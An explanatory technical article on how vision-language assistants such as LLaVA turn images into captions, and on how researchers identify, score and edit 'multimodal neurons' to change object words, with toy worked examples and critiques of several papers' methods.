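# Editing multimodal neurons to change the image descriptions of vision-language assistants

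## How a vision-language assistant turns an image into words

A vision-language assistant is an AI model that takes a picture and a request in words and answers in text. Asked to describe a photograph, it may reply "a white cat sleeping in a tree". A common design has three parts: an image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers; an adapter, a small network that passes the encoder's output to the language model; and the language model, which writes the text. The language model contains hundreds of thousands of small units called neurons, some of which make particular object words more likely to appear in the description. Researchers have found ways to identify the neurons behind a word such as "cat" and alter them so that the assistant drops the word or replaces it with another, even though the photograph is unchanged.

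Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the LLaVA family, the best-studied assistants of this kind, in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, edited a LLaVA whose language model is LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, a chat model from Meta with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. This section uses the numbers from their set-up to follow one image through the model.

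### From pixels to image tokens

The assistant first resizes the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels. Its encoder, ViT-L/14, cuts the photograph into 16 rows of 16 square patches, each 14 pixels wide, for a total of 256. This encoder is the image half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on pictures and captions to give a picture and a fitting caption similar vectors. It outputs one vector of 1,024 numbers per patch. The encoder can combine information from all the patches when it computes each vector, so the vector for a patch of white fur can already hold information about the rest of the scene.

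The language model works with longer vectors. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and gives each a vector of 5,120 numbers. The adapter converts patch vectors to this length. In the original LLaVA, it does so by multiplying each patch vector by a single matrix. The result is an image token, a vector in the same format as a word's vector, though it need not match the vector of any actual word. The number of image tokens varies between designs. LLaVA 1.5 cuts the image into 576 patches, while InstructBLIP, another assistant that Pan and colleagues edited, condenses the image into 32 tokens that no longer correspond to squares of the photograph.

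Liu and colleagues left the encoder unchanged. They first trained only the adapter, on 595,000 images with captions, and then trained the adapter and the language model together on 158,000 sample exchanges about images. A model can write passable captions without the second stage. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained only the adapter in nine combinations of encoder and language model. The resulting captions averaged 6.0 out of 10 on an automated quality scale, against 8.5 for Qwen2-VL, a fully trained assistant. So the units that produce "cat" in a caption can belong to a language model trained only on text.

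The language model then receives one sequence made up of the 256 image tokens, the request ("Describe the image in few words.") and the opening words "An image of", which Pan and colleagues added because they gave better captions. Each position in the sequence can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Since the request comes after the image tokens, whatever the language model computes at those tokens depends on the image alone. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) makes use of this.

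### Forty rounds of addition

At every position the language model keeps one vector of 5,120 numbers, which researchers call the residual stream and which will go here by the plainer name of running state. It starts as the token's own vector. Each layer then adds two things to it:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $h^{l}$ is the running state after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the output of the layer's attention units, and $m^{l}$ is the output of its feed-forward units. Attention moves information between positions, while the feed-forward units work on each position separately. Each layer adds to the state without overwriting it, so a later layer can cancel an earlier addition only by adding its opposite.

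Attention is therefore the only route by which information about the cat in the picture can reach the words. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) studied this route in LLaVA 1.5 in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. They first replaced the image tokens covering an object, and the tokens right next to them, with an average token that carries no information about the particular picture. Replacing about 33 of the 576 tokens this way removed the object from 72% of the descriptions that had named it, compared with 2% when they replaced 40 tokens at random. Then, on a hand-picked set of 100 questions, they blocked attention from the object tokens to the last position, where the answer forms. Blocking it in layers 1 to 10 did not reduce performance, but blocking it in layers 15 to 24 cut performance to 82% of its normal level, and blocking it in every layer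 cut it to 67%. Because the loss was only partial, some of the information must travel by other paths, perhaps through neighbouring patches or the words in between.

A neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. It takes a weighted sum of the running state at one position, applies a fixed non-linear function and outputs a single number, its activation. Each neuron has a separate activation at every image token and word token, and Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) recorded all of them in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*. They counted 11,008 neurons in each of the 32 layers of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, or 352,256 in all. The 13-billion-parameter model has more than half a million. Pan and colleagues label each neuron by layer and number, so L20.U188 is neuron 188 of layer 20.

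Each neuron also has a write vector: the 5,120 output weights that determine what it adds to the running state. With $o_i$ for the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ for its write vector, the layer's feed-forward output is

$$m^{l} = \sum_i o_i^{l}\, w_i^{l}$$

A neuron's activation varies across images and positions, but its write vector is a set of parameters that stays fixed after training. The neuron therefore always changes the state along the same line, and only the size of the change (and sometimes its sign) varies.

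### From the last state to a word

Suppose the assistant has written "An image of a white" and must choose the next token. It takes the running state at the last position, the one for "white", after layer 40, and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one vector of 5,120 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a logit, a score for how well the state matches that token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Pan and colleagues used greedy decoding, which means always choosing the token with the highest score. The assistant adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence and repeats the whole computation for the next one.

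The final state is a sum, and multiplying a sum by a vector gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding the results, so the logit is also a sum of parts. For example, a toy model could have a state of two numbers instead of 5,120 and a vocabulary of three words, with the unembedding vectors (2, 1) for "cat", (1, 2) for "monkey" and (−1, 1) for "tree".

| Part of the final state | What it adds | "cat" | "monkey" | "tree" |
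|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Attention, all layers | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron A: activation 3, write vector (0.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Neuron B: activation 2, write vector (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Final state | (2.5, 2) | 7 | 6.5 | −0.5 |

"Cat" has the highest score, 7, and neuron A contributes 3 of that. This contribution is the neuron's activation times the match between its write vector and the unembedding vector for "cat", or 3 × (0.5 × 2 + 0 × 1). Pan and colleagues rank neurons by this contribution score. Setting neuron A's activation to zero changes the scores to 4, 5 and 1, so the toy model writes "monkey", which previously had the second-highest score. This is an activation edit, which changes a value while the model runs. Leaving the activation at 3 and changing the write vector to (0, 0.5) gives scores of 5.5, 8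 and 2.5, so "monkey" leads by a wider margin. This is a weight edit, which changes a parameter and therefore affects every later image.

Before this idea was used on images, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) applied it to text-only models in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They split the feed-forward output into these single-vector updates and found that many of them promote a concept a person can recognise. They then used the updates to cut the toxicity of text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by almost half.

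The table simplifies a real model in two ways. It omits layer normalisation, which rescales the running state before the unembedding by an amount that depends on the whole state. Pan and colleagues also leave this step out of their derivation, as an approximation. More seriously, the table shows only direct pushes. A neuron halfway up the model adds to a state that about twenty later layers read, so silencing it also changes the activations of later neurons, which the table treats as fixed. A high score therefore makes a neuron a good candidate for editing, but only running the edited model shows what the edit does.

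### Reading the state before the end

The logit lens multiplies the running state after an intermediate layer by the unembedding, as though it were the final state, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. If the toy model's neurons came after all its attention, the state just before them would be (1, 1), and the lens would give "cat" and "monkey" the same score of 3, a tie that the neurons would then break.

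The lens also partly works at the image tokens. This is surprising because LLaVA's training scores only the words of the answer, so nothing directly pushes the state at a patch towards the name of what the patch shows. Yet in *Encoded but Unused*, the patches of a plate decode to nothing useful in LLaVA's early layers but to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. Neo and colleagues measured how common this is using 170 photographs with one large object each. In the best layer for each photograph, usually about three-quarters of the way up, an average of 23.7% of the object's patches had the right object word as their top token. For the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B, the share was 6.5%.

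A patch that the logit lens decodes to nonsense may still hold plenty of information, so nonsense output is weak evidence that the cat is missing from that patch. The lens can only return single vocabulary tokens, and it compares every layer with the same fixed vectors, which suit the last layers best. Krojer and colleagues instead compared the states at image tokens with a large store of states from ordinary sentences. Across 15 assistants and all layers, their method gave a fitting description for 68% of image tokens, compared with 24% for the logit lens. The 24% is similar to Neo and colleagues' figure only by coincidence. It counts any fitting word among the top five, as judged by GPT-5, whose verdicts agreed substantially with those of human annotators.

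Applying the same reading to a single neuron's write vector shows which words the neuron promotes, without using an image. For neuron L31.U9192 in their LLaVA model, Pan and colleagues got "church", "Church", "churches" and the German "Kirche" and "Kirchen".

### Two edits to a white cat

The LLaVA model that Pan and colleagues edited originally described one photograph as "a white cat sleeping in a tree". After they changed the write vectors of a few neurons that contribute to "cat", it described the same photograph as "a white monkey sleeping in a tree". This kind of edit, called a swap, is meant to replace one object word with another and leave the rest of the description unchanged. A removal is meant only to make the object word disappear from the description, regardless of what replaces it.

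One good caption is weak evidence that an editing method is reliable or that an edit has generality and locality. A method is reliable if it produces the intended change in a large share of attempted edits, not just in the published examples. An edit has generality if it also works on other images of the same object and other wordings of the request. For example, if an edit makes the assistant describe a white cat in a tree as a white monkey in a tree, it should also turn a different cat into a monkey when the user asks "What animal is this?". An edit has locality if everything it was not meant to change stays the same, including the whiteness, the tree, and the description of any photograph without a cat.

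## What makes a neuron multimodal

Pan and colleagues call the neurons behind the cat-to-monkey swap multimodal neurons, but other researchers use the same name for neurons they picked out with quite different tests. The tests rely on two definitions, one based on a neuron's response and the other on its effect. A neuron is multimodal by response if it is active for a concept in both images and text. For example, a dog neuron would have a high activation at the image tokens that cover a dog and also at the word "dog" in a sentence. A neuron is multimodal by effect if, given an image, it makes the model more likely to output the matching word.

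### A neuron that passes only one test

Suppose a neuron becomes active whenever the model is about to write "dog", and its write vector has a dot product of 1.5 with the unembedding vector for "dog". When the model is given a photograph of a dog and the opening words "An image of a", the neuron has an activation of 2 at the last token, so it adds 3 to the logit for "dog". When the model is given only the text "The animal that barks at the postman is a", it is again about to write "dog", and the neuron again has an activation of 2 and adds 3 to the logit.

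This neuron passes the effect test because it helped produce the word "dog" in a description of a dog, but it did not process visual information. Other parts of the model had already predicted "dog" from the image tokens, and the neuron made that word more likely, as it does in any text.

Conversely, a neuron could be active both at the patches that show a dog and at the word "dog", while its write vector matches no word and only supplies input that later layers use. It would pass the response test but have a contribution score near zero.

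For a swap, a neuron's effect matters more than its response, because the edit rewrites what the neuron adds to the running state. An editor could therefore use the first neuron. But that neuron can activate without a picture, so a weight edit meant for image descriptions would also change what the model writes about dogs in a conversation with no images.

### Units in CLIP that respond to pictures of words

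The term "multimodal neuron" comes from neuroscience. In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues reported single cells in the human brain that responded to one person across very different inputs. The best-known cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported similar units in CLIP, including one that responded to a photograph of a spider, an image of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, in costume or drawn.

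All of these inputs are pictures. Goh and colleagues studied the ResNet-50 version of CLIP's image encoder, an older type of network than the ViT-L/14 in LLaVA. The encoder never receives word tokens, so "text" here means writing that appears inside an image. The team found that CLIP relied on this writing to classify images, and confirmed that a misleading word in the picture could cause a misclassification.

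These units therefore meet a version of the response definition restricted to pictures. The effect definition does not apply to them, because an image encoder writes no text. It is not very surprising that CLIP has them, since its training rewards similar vectors for a picture of a spider and a caption about a spider, and a unit that responds to both in the same way is a natural way to produce those vectors. It was less clear whether such units would appear in a model trained only on text.

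### A language model that had never seen an image

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied multimodal neurons in a captioning system that joined a language model to an image encoder. The language model was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, trained only on text and kept frozen. The image encoder was BEIT, which had learned from images without any captions. A single linear layer connected the two and was the only part that learned from pairs of images and captions. It converted each of BEIT's 196 patch vectors from 1,024 numbers to the 4,096 that GPT-J uses for a token. GPT-J then received the 196 image tokens and the words "A picture of", and wrote the rest of the caption.

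Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that, in a system like this, the translation from image to words happens inside the language model, GPT-J, rather than in the linear layer before it. They looked up the five vocabulary tokens nearest to each image token for 1,000 photographs, and did the same for 1,000 random vectors. They then rated the word lists with CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a text fits a picture. The image tokens averaged 19.17 and the random vectors 19.22, while nouns from human descriptions of the same photographs averaged 27.89. For a photograph of a snowboarder, the tokens nearest to one patch were "vanilla", "Poc", "Heritage", "Tarant" and "bridge".

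They then looked for the neurons that do this, using a gradient-based score for how much a neuron's activation at an image token affected the first noun of the caption (explained in the next section). Most of the top-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10. In layer 14, neuron 2019 was active on horses, and its write vector promotes "horses", "racing" and "ponies".

Only about half of the high-scoring neurons passed a readability filter requiring at least 7 of a neuron's top 10 tokens to be English words of three or more letters. L9.U15864 failed because it promotes fragments such as "lihood" along with "Advertisements", though it ranked in the top 20 for five of the seven example images. For the neurons that passed, the promoted words matched the image about as well as GPT-J's own captions did (23.43 against 23.62 on CLIPScore), and better than words from neurons paired with the wrong images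 (21.74).

These neurons come closer to satisfying both definitions than the "dog" neuron above, because the score uses their activation at the image tokens. Schwettmann and colleagues also tested the visual response separately. For 12 kinds of object, they marked the 5% of the picture where a neuron was most active and compared that area with a human-drawn outline of the object. The multimodal neurons matched the outlines better than random neurons from the same layers. For text, however, their evidence covers only what the neurons write. They did not check whether the horse neuron is also active when GPT-J reads a story about horses, which the response definition would require.

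### Counting neurons by their response

Xu and colleagues applied the response definition to every neuron in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5. They ran 23,000 images with detailed descriptions through the model and kept, for each neuron, the 50 samples that activated it most. They scaled each neuron's activations from 0 to 10 and counted a sample as visual if more than 4 image tokens had an activation above 2, and as textual if more than 2 word tokens had an activation above 3. A sample that met both conditions counted as multimodal. They took the share of multimodal samples among the 50 as the probability that the neuron was multimodal.

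About 5.5% of LLaVA's neurons, or roughly 19,000, had a probability above 80% of being multimodal. In InternVL 2.5, an assistant with a different language model, the figure was 3.5%. In both models the clearest multimodal neurons were more common in the high layers. One was active on image patches showing a pile of doughnuts and on the word "doughnuts" in the description. Another was active on zebras in the picture and on words like "walking" and "standing" in the text, so the shared concept need not be an object.

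The counts depend on criteria that don't test whether a neuron responds to the same concept in the image and the text. A neuron that is active at a few patches of sky and at three unrelated words in the description meets these criteria, just as the doughnut neuron does. Xu and colleagues report that the two responses usually did agree in meaning, and they partly checked this. GPT-4o wrote a one-sentence explanation for each of 800 multimodal neurons, and the researchers used it to predict the neuron's activations on other samples. The correlation between predicted and real activations averaged 0.235, where 1 would be perfect. This correlation is weak, though that may be partly due to the explanations or the prediction method.

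I think the main limit on these figures is that every word token in this data came after an image. Attention can carry information from the image patches to the word "doughnuts", so a high activation there may still be a response to the picture. Running the descriptions through the model without their images would show how many of the 19,000 neurons respond to the text itself.

### The edited neurons under both tests

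Pan and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on the model's output. Their contribution score uses each neuron's activation at the last token only. In the white cat example that token is the word "white", so the score would not distinguish a neuron that responds to the picture from one that is active whenever "cat" comes next, with or without a picture.

Some high-scoring neurons are plainly not visual. When the vocabulary splits a noun into pieces, Pan and colleagues score only the first piece, and for one photograph of a figurine the top neuron for "toy" was L39.U98, which promotes "to", "To" and "TO". Since "to" is among the most common words in English, this neuron probably has little to do with toys. Another neuron, L39.U212, promotes a blank, the digit 1 and a hyphen, yet it ranked in the top four for "dirt" and "fence" in one photograph and for "fists" in another. On a photograph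 of a church, it had the highest activation of any neuron at the last token. The score multiplies activation by match, so a neuron with a very large activation can rank high even if it matches the word only weakly.

Separate evidence that these neurons respond to images comes from heatmaps. Pan and colleagues took the neurons with the highest scores for a word and read their activations at LLaVA's 256 image tokens. They arranged the activations in a 16 by 16 grid and stretched it over the photograph as a heatmap. For a man in a yellow hat, the neurons for "hat" were most active around the hat. Heatmaps for an owl on a pole, a box of beer bottles and a boat on a lake show a similar pattern.

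This is limited evidence that some of the neurons respond to the picture. The paper includes heatmaps only for LLaVA, because the image tokens of the other two assistants do not form a square grid. It shows a handful of examples and does not measure their overlap with the object, a measurement Schwettmann and colleagues had made. Many of the maps average 10, 100 or even 1,000 neurons, which tells us little about any one of them. The accompanying masks always keep the most active 5% of the picture, so even a neuron that is barely active at the image tokens produces a bright patch somewhere.

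As a further test, Pan and colleagues shuffled the order of the image tokens and found that mostly the same neurons ranked highest. But the comparison covers only words that appear in the captions both before and after shuffling, and a neuron that simply tracks the upcoming word would also pass.

Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, object to last-token scoring for much this reason, so they also select neurons by their response to the image. They used MiniGPT-4, an assistant based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For 90 photographs covering 30 kinds of object, they used software to remove the object and fill the gap from its surroundings. They kept neurons whose activation in at least one image token was much higher with the object than without it, then used gradients to discard those with little influence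 on the object's name. This is a better test of visual response than a heatmap because it compares the same scene with and without the object. However, Sato and Takagi set the thresholds by hand for each photograph.

Their lists include examples of the second kind of mismatch. The write vector of L29.U1308, a neuron selected for "pizza", promotes "dorf", "tring" and "SError", which a person would not connect with pizza. The neuron's activation depends on the pizza, and the gradient suggests that it influences the word, presumably through later layers.

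A more encouraging case appears in both papers. Sato and Takagi selected L21.U7122 for a bicycle, and its top tokens are "bi", "cy" and "cycle". Pan and colleagues list a neuron with the same layer and number, and nearly the same tokens, for "motorcycle" in mPLUG-Owl2, another assistant built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. One team found it through its activation at image tokens and the other through its contribution at the last token. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and both assistants probably inherited the neuron from the text-only model. That would fit what Schwettmann and colleagues found in GPT-J.

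### Where the picture turns into words

The three selection methods find multimodal neurons in different layers. Schwettmann and colleagues found them mostly in layers 5 to 10 of 28, whereas Pan and colleagues found them mainly in the higher layers. Part of the difference must come from the token position at which each method scores neurons. Image tokens contain information about the object from the first layer, but the last token contains it only after attention has moved it there.

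Sato and Takagi compared the three methods in one model, MiniGPT-4, and the methods still disagreed. The gradient score of Schwettmann and colleagues favoured earlier layers, Sato and Takagi's own method favoured the middle and later ones, and Pan and colleagues' score picked neurons almost entirely from the final layer. The last result is a poor guide to the neurons that Pan and colleagues edited, because Sato and Takagi averaged the score over the image tokens instead of reading it at the last token. What a final-layer neuron adds at an image token cannot reach the caption, because no later attention layer can move it.

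Later work has also weakened the claim that image tokens carry no word meaning when they enter the language model. The nearest-token test can miss such meaning, as the logit lens can. Krojer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing image tokens with states from ordinary sentences. Their method found 68% of image tokens readable on average across all layers, and that average could not be much above 50% if the tokens became readable only halfway up the model. So in many of their 15 assistants the image tokens must be readable well before the middle, although the average doesn't show whether they are readable at the first layer.

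The two findings are compatible because an image token can be far from every entry in the vocabulary and still be close to what the language model computes from text about the same thing. The systems also differ, since BEIT was trained without captions, while encoders like CLIP have already learned something about how people describe pictures. On this reading, the adapter places the image tokens where the language model already represents related meanings, and the neurons that Pan and colleagues edited later turn that meaning into a particular word at the last position. Editing those neurons' write vectors would then leave the image tokens' representation of the cat unchanged.

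## Scoring how much each neuron contributes to a word

To edit the word "cat", Pan and colleagues had to pick a handful of neurons out of more than half a million. Silencing each neuron in turn and regenerating the caption would show which ones matter, but it would take more than half a million runs for one photograph. Researchers instead rank neurons by a score that can be computed for all of them together. The two main scores both multiply a neuron's activity by how much that activity matters for the word. They differ in how they measure that importance and in whether they use the image tokens or the last token.

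### Activation times gradient

The gradient of a logit with respect to some number inside the model is the rate at which the logit changes when that number changes slightly and every later step adjusts to it. Schwettmann and colleagues found this rate for the input of every neuron in GPT-J at every image token, and multiplied it by the input itself:

$$g_{i,t} = z_i \, \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial z_i}$$

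Here $y_t$ is the logit of word $t$, and $z_i$ is the weighted sum of neuron $i$'s inputs, before the non-linear function. GPT-J's non-linear function outputs 0 for an input of 0, so setting $z_i$ to 0 silences the neuron. The product of $z_i$ and the gradient of $y_t$ with respect to $z_i$ therefore estimates how far the logit would fall if someone silenced the neuron at that image token. If $z_i$ is 2 and the logit rises by 0.3 per unit of $z_i$, the estimate is 0.6.

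The estimate assumes that the rate stays constant down to zero, which it usually doesn't, and Schwettmann and colleagues call the score a rough heuristic. The scores are fast to compute because a single backward pass, the computation that training uses to find gradients, gives the score of every neuron at every image token for one word.

They scored the caption's first noun because it comes soon after the image tokens, so the words already written have less influence on it. If the vocabulary splits the noun into pieces, they scored only the first piece.

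Each neuron gets a separate score at each of the 196 image tokens, so the same neuron can appear several times in one ranking. High scores also cluster by patch. For a photograph whose top neurons promote words like "driver", "traffic" and "vehicles", 19 of the 20 highest scores came from a single patch. In the formula, a neuron's gradient depends on how strongly the word depends on the running state at that patch. All the neurons in a layer share this factor, which may explain the clustering. A high score can therefore reflect an influential patch as much as an influential neuron. The largest score in the published lists is 0.021, so no single neuron at a single patch contributes much to a word.

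### Activation times match

Pan and colleagues wanted a score that needs no gradient, and they derived one from the way the running state builds up. After the last layer $L$, the state at the last token is the starting vector plus everything the layers added:

$$h^{L} = h^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( a^{l} + m^{l} \right)$$

The logit of word $t$ is the product of this state with the word's unembedding vector $u_t$. Multiplying the sum out gives

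$$y_t = u_t \cdot h^{0} + \sum_{l} u_t \cdot a^{l} + \sum_{l} u_t \cdot m^{l}$$

Replacing $m^l$ with its sum over neurons, each an activation $o_i^l$ times a write vector $w_i^l$, turns the last term into

$$\sum_{l} \sum_{i} o_i^{l} \left( w_i^{l} \cdot u_t \right)$$

Each item in this double sum belongs to one neuron and one word, and it is the contribution score:

$$s_{i,t}^{l} = o_i^{l} \left( w_i^{l} \cdot u_t \right)$$

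The activation comes from the ordinary run that generated the caption, and the match in brackets comes from the model's fixed weights. Pan and colleagues found the nouns in each caption with a standard language-processing tool. For each noun, they scored every neuron and ranked the neurons from all layers together. For "a white cat sleeping in a tree", this gives one list for "cat" and another for "tree", each using the activations at the token just before the noun.

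A word's scores can be concentrated in one neuron or spread across several. In LLaVA's description of a red motorcycle parked near a beach, the top neuron for "beach" scored 2.98 and the next one 0.70. For "motorcycle", the top five ranged from 0.91 to 0.53. Editing one neuron might shift "beach", while "motorcycle" depends on several neurons with similar scores.

### Three neurons and two words

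A toy model shows how the two scores can disagree. It has the same unembedding vectors as the earlier example, (2, 1) for "cat" and (1, 2) for "monkey". It has no attention, and its running state starts at (0, 0). Neuron 1 is in the first layer, and neurons 2 and 3 are in the second. Neuron 2 always has an activation of 3. Neuron 3's activation is twice the second number in the running state.

Neuron 1 has an activation of 2 and a write vector of (0, 0.5), so it adds (0, 1) to the state. That gives neuron 3 an activation of 2.

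| Neuron | Activation | Write vector | Direct score, "cat" | Direct score, "monkey" | Fall in "cat" if silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first layer) | 2 | (0, 0.5) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 (second layer) | 3 | (0.5, 0) | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 (second layer) | 2 | (1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The direct scores add up to logits of 8 for "cat" and 5.5 for "monkey", so the model writes "cat". Neuron 3 has the highest direct score for "cat" and neuron 1 the lowest. But silencing neuron 1 also silences neuron 3, which depends on it. This lowers the "cat" logit by 5 points, 1 from neuron 1 and 4 from neuron 3, more than silencing either of the other two does.

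At the same token, the gradient score gives 5, 3 and 4, which exactly match the falls in the last column because the gradient includes the path through neuron 3. However, the scores no longer add up to the logit: they total 12 instead of 8, since the four points from neuron 3 count once for neuron 3 and again for neuron 1.

The two scores agree for neurons 2 and 3 because only the unembedding comes after them. The gradient of the logit with respect to each neuron's activation is therefore the dot product of its write vector and the word's unembedding vector. In general, the direct score is the activation times the part of the gradient that doesn't pass through later layers.

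### What the direct score leaves out

The direct score ranks two neurons in the wrong order when the lower-scoring neuron's indirect effect, through later layers, exceeds the other's by more than the gap between their scores. In the toy model, neuron 3 led neuron 1 by 3 points, but neuron 1 had 4 points of indirect effect that neuron 3 lacked. The score can miss the most for early neurons, which have many layers after them, and it misses nothing for neurons in the final layer. This may be part of the reason that Pan and colleagues found their neurons mainly in the higher layers.

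Later layers can also cancel part of a neuron's effect. Suppose a neuron in layer 20 raises the "cat" logit by 3, and this causes a neuron in layer 30 to lower it by 2. The first neuron's direct score is still 3, although silencing it would lower the logit by only 1.

The gradient score is not a safe replacement for the direct score, because it can also rank neurons wrongly. If neuron 3's activation in the toy model is changed to twice the state's second number minus 1.5, or zero if that is negative, its activation becomes 0.5 and it adds 1 to "cat". Silencing neuron 1 then lowers "cat" by 2, and silencing neuron 2 lowers it by 3. But neuron 1's gradient score is still 5, because the rate of change at its current activation is the same as before, and the formula assumes this rate holds until neuron 1's activation reaches zero, even though neuron 3 switches off before then. The gradient score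 therefore wrongly ranks neuron 1 first, while the direct score correctly ranks neuron 2 first.

The direct score leaves out attention in two ways. First, Pan and colleagues set aside the attention term in the derivation, which also contributes directly to a word's logit. This doesn't change the order of the neurons, but it hides how much of the word they explain. For example, the top neuron for "cat" might add 3 points to the word's logit while attention adds 15. Second, the score doesn't count a neuron's activity at the image tokens, which attention carries to the last token, even when that activity is the step that recognised the cat.

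In LLaMA models, the final layer normalisation divides the running state by its overall size and multiplies each of its numbers by a learned constant. The division is the same for every neuron at a given position, so it cannot change their order for one word. It does make scores hard to compare across words or photographs, because a score of 2.98 for "beach" and one of 0.91 for "motorcycle" come from different positions with different divisors. The learned constants could change the order, but it would be easy to build them into the unembedding vectors beforehand.

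The score also measures a neuron's contribution to one word at a time, whereas the model's choice depends on the differences between words' logits. In the toy model, neuron 1 has a positive score for "cat", but its direct effect adds 2 points to "monkey" and only 1 to "cat". A neuron that promotes every animal equally would rank high for "cat" without making the model favour "cat" over "monkey".

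Scoring only the first piece of a split noun ranked a neuron for "to" highest for "toy". It can also misdirect an edit. When LLaVA described a plant in a greenhouse, the second-ranked neuron for "greenhouse" was one that promotes "red", "green", "yellow" and "blue", and the third promotes "white", "silver" and "brown". These colour neurons rank high because the first piece of the word is "green". Editing them to remove the greenhouse from the caption would risk changing the colours of other things in it.

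### A comparison on 1,000 photographs

Pan and colleagues compared three ways of ranking neurons in LLaVA, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2, using 1,000 random images from SBU Captions, a collection of more than a million captioned Flickr photographs. The first used their own direct score. The second used the gradient score, taking each neuron's highest value over all image tokens so that a neuron could appear only once. The third used activation at the last token alone.

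For every noun in a caption, they took the ten highest-ranked neurons and listed the ten tokens that each neuron's write vector promotes most. They then measured how similar those tokens were to the noun using BERTScore, MoverScore and BLEURT, three automated measures of text similarity that rely on language models. On each, a higher score means greater similarity.

| Assistant | Ranking | BERTScore | MoverScore | BLEURT |
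|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Activation alone | 0.236 | 0.664 | 0.086 |
| | Gradient | 0.652 | 0.678 | 0.100 |
| | Direct | 0.794 | 0.730 | 0.214 |
| InstructBLIP | Activation alone | 0.626 | 0.656 | 0.071 |
| | Gradient | 0.339 | 0.663 | 0.089 |
| | Direct | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.160 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Activation alone | 0.360 | 0.664 | 0.068 |
| | Gradient | 0.620 | 0.675 | 0.101 |
| | Direct | 0.730 | 0.715 | 0.183 |

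The direct score came first in all nine comparisons, but the size of its lead is hard to interpret. By BERTScore, activation alone scored far below the gradient in LLaVA and far above it in InstructBLIP, while by MoverScore the two were almost equal in every assistant. A middling BERTScore also does not guarantee related meaning. Activation alone reached 0.626 in InstructBLIP, yet the top neurons it selected for a photograph of a church promote emoticons, "anyway" and "restored".

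A more basic problem is that the test favours the direct score by design. The tokens that a neuron promotes most are those whose unembedding vectors best match its write vector. The direct score multiplies the neuron's activation by that same match for the chosen noun, so neurons that score highly for "church" will tend to have "church" among their top tokens. One could probably do well on this test by choosing neurons from the weights alone, without showing the model a photograph.

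The result is still informative because the direct score also requires the neuron to be active. It shows that some neurons matching the noun are active when these assistants are about to produce it, which would not happen if attention alone chose the words. It doesn't show that those neurons matter more than the ones the gradient picks. In mPLUG-Owl2, the three neurons with the highest gradient scores for "church" included one that promotes "snow", "ice" and "winter". The church stood in snow, so this neuron may have responded to the scene and influenced the word through later layers, or it may have been a false positive. A similarity test gives it a low score in both cases.

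The lists for individual photographs in the paper's appendix also require some care. For the red motorcycle, the InstructBLIP rows repeat LLaVA's, including neurons in layers 34, 36 and 39, although InstructBLIP's language model has only 32 layers. The averages above come from a separate calculation.

Pan and colleagues present lower computation as a main advantage of their score. The direct score needs only the run that generated the caption, while the gradient method also needs a backward pass, which has to keep the intermediate values of every layer in memory. But the gradient method needs only one such pass per noun, so the extra computation and memory are a weak reason to prefer the direct score when editing a few words.

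### Scoring by task and by pathway

For assistants that can generate pictures as well as text, it matters whether a neuron contributes to the word "cat" or to a drawing of a cat. *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Fang et al., 2024) introduces NAM, a method designed to separate the neurons behind generated text from those behind generated images. The direct score has no obvious counterpart for a picture, because a picture often has no single token, and so no unembedding vector, to match against.

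*From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) addresses the problem of pathways with a method called HONES, which keeps the direct score but measures how much of it depends on the attention that brings in relevant information. HONES ranks neurons for a whole task, such as captioning or answering questions about an image, rather than for a single word.

HONES starts with attention heads, the parallel units in each attention layer that separately choose which positions to copy information from. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measured how much worse the assistant did on the task. They used the average because replacing the output with zero might put the model in an unnatural state. They kept the heads that mattered most, 30 in LLaVA 1.5 and 25 in Qwen2.5-VL, since adding more made little difference.

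They then computed every neuron's direct score twice for each of these heads, once normally and once with that head's output replaced. If a neuron's score dropped from 3 to 1, it received 2 points for that head, and if the score rose, it received none. The final score averages these points over thousands of images and over the heads, with more weight on the heads that mattered more. A neuron that promotes a word regardless of what these heads output therefore scores near zero, even if it promotes the word strongly. The "dog" neuron from the previous section, which promotes "dog" whether or not there is a picture, might still score well, because it is active only when other parts of the model have predicted the word.

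HONES also changes the target of the score from one token's unembedding vector to the average of the vectors for all the tokens in the correct answer, scaled to length 1. The second half of "greenhouse" would therefore count too. For captions, the average gives more weight to rare tokens. With natural logarithms, a token that occurs in every caption gets a weight of 1, and one that occurs in 7 out of 7,000 captions gets about 7.8.

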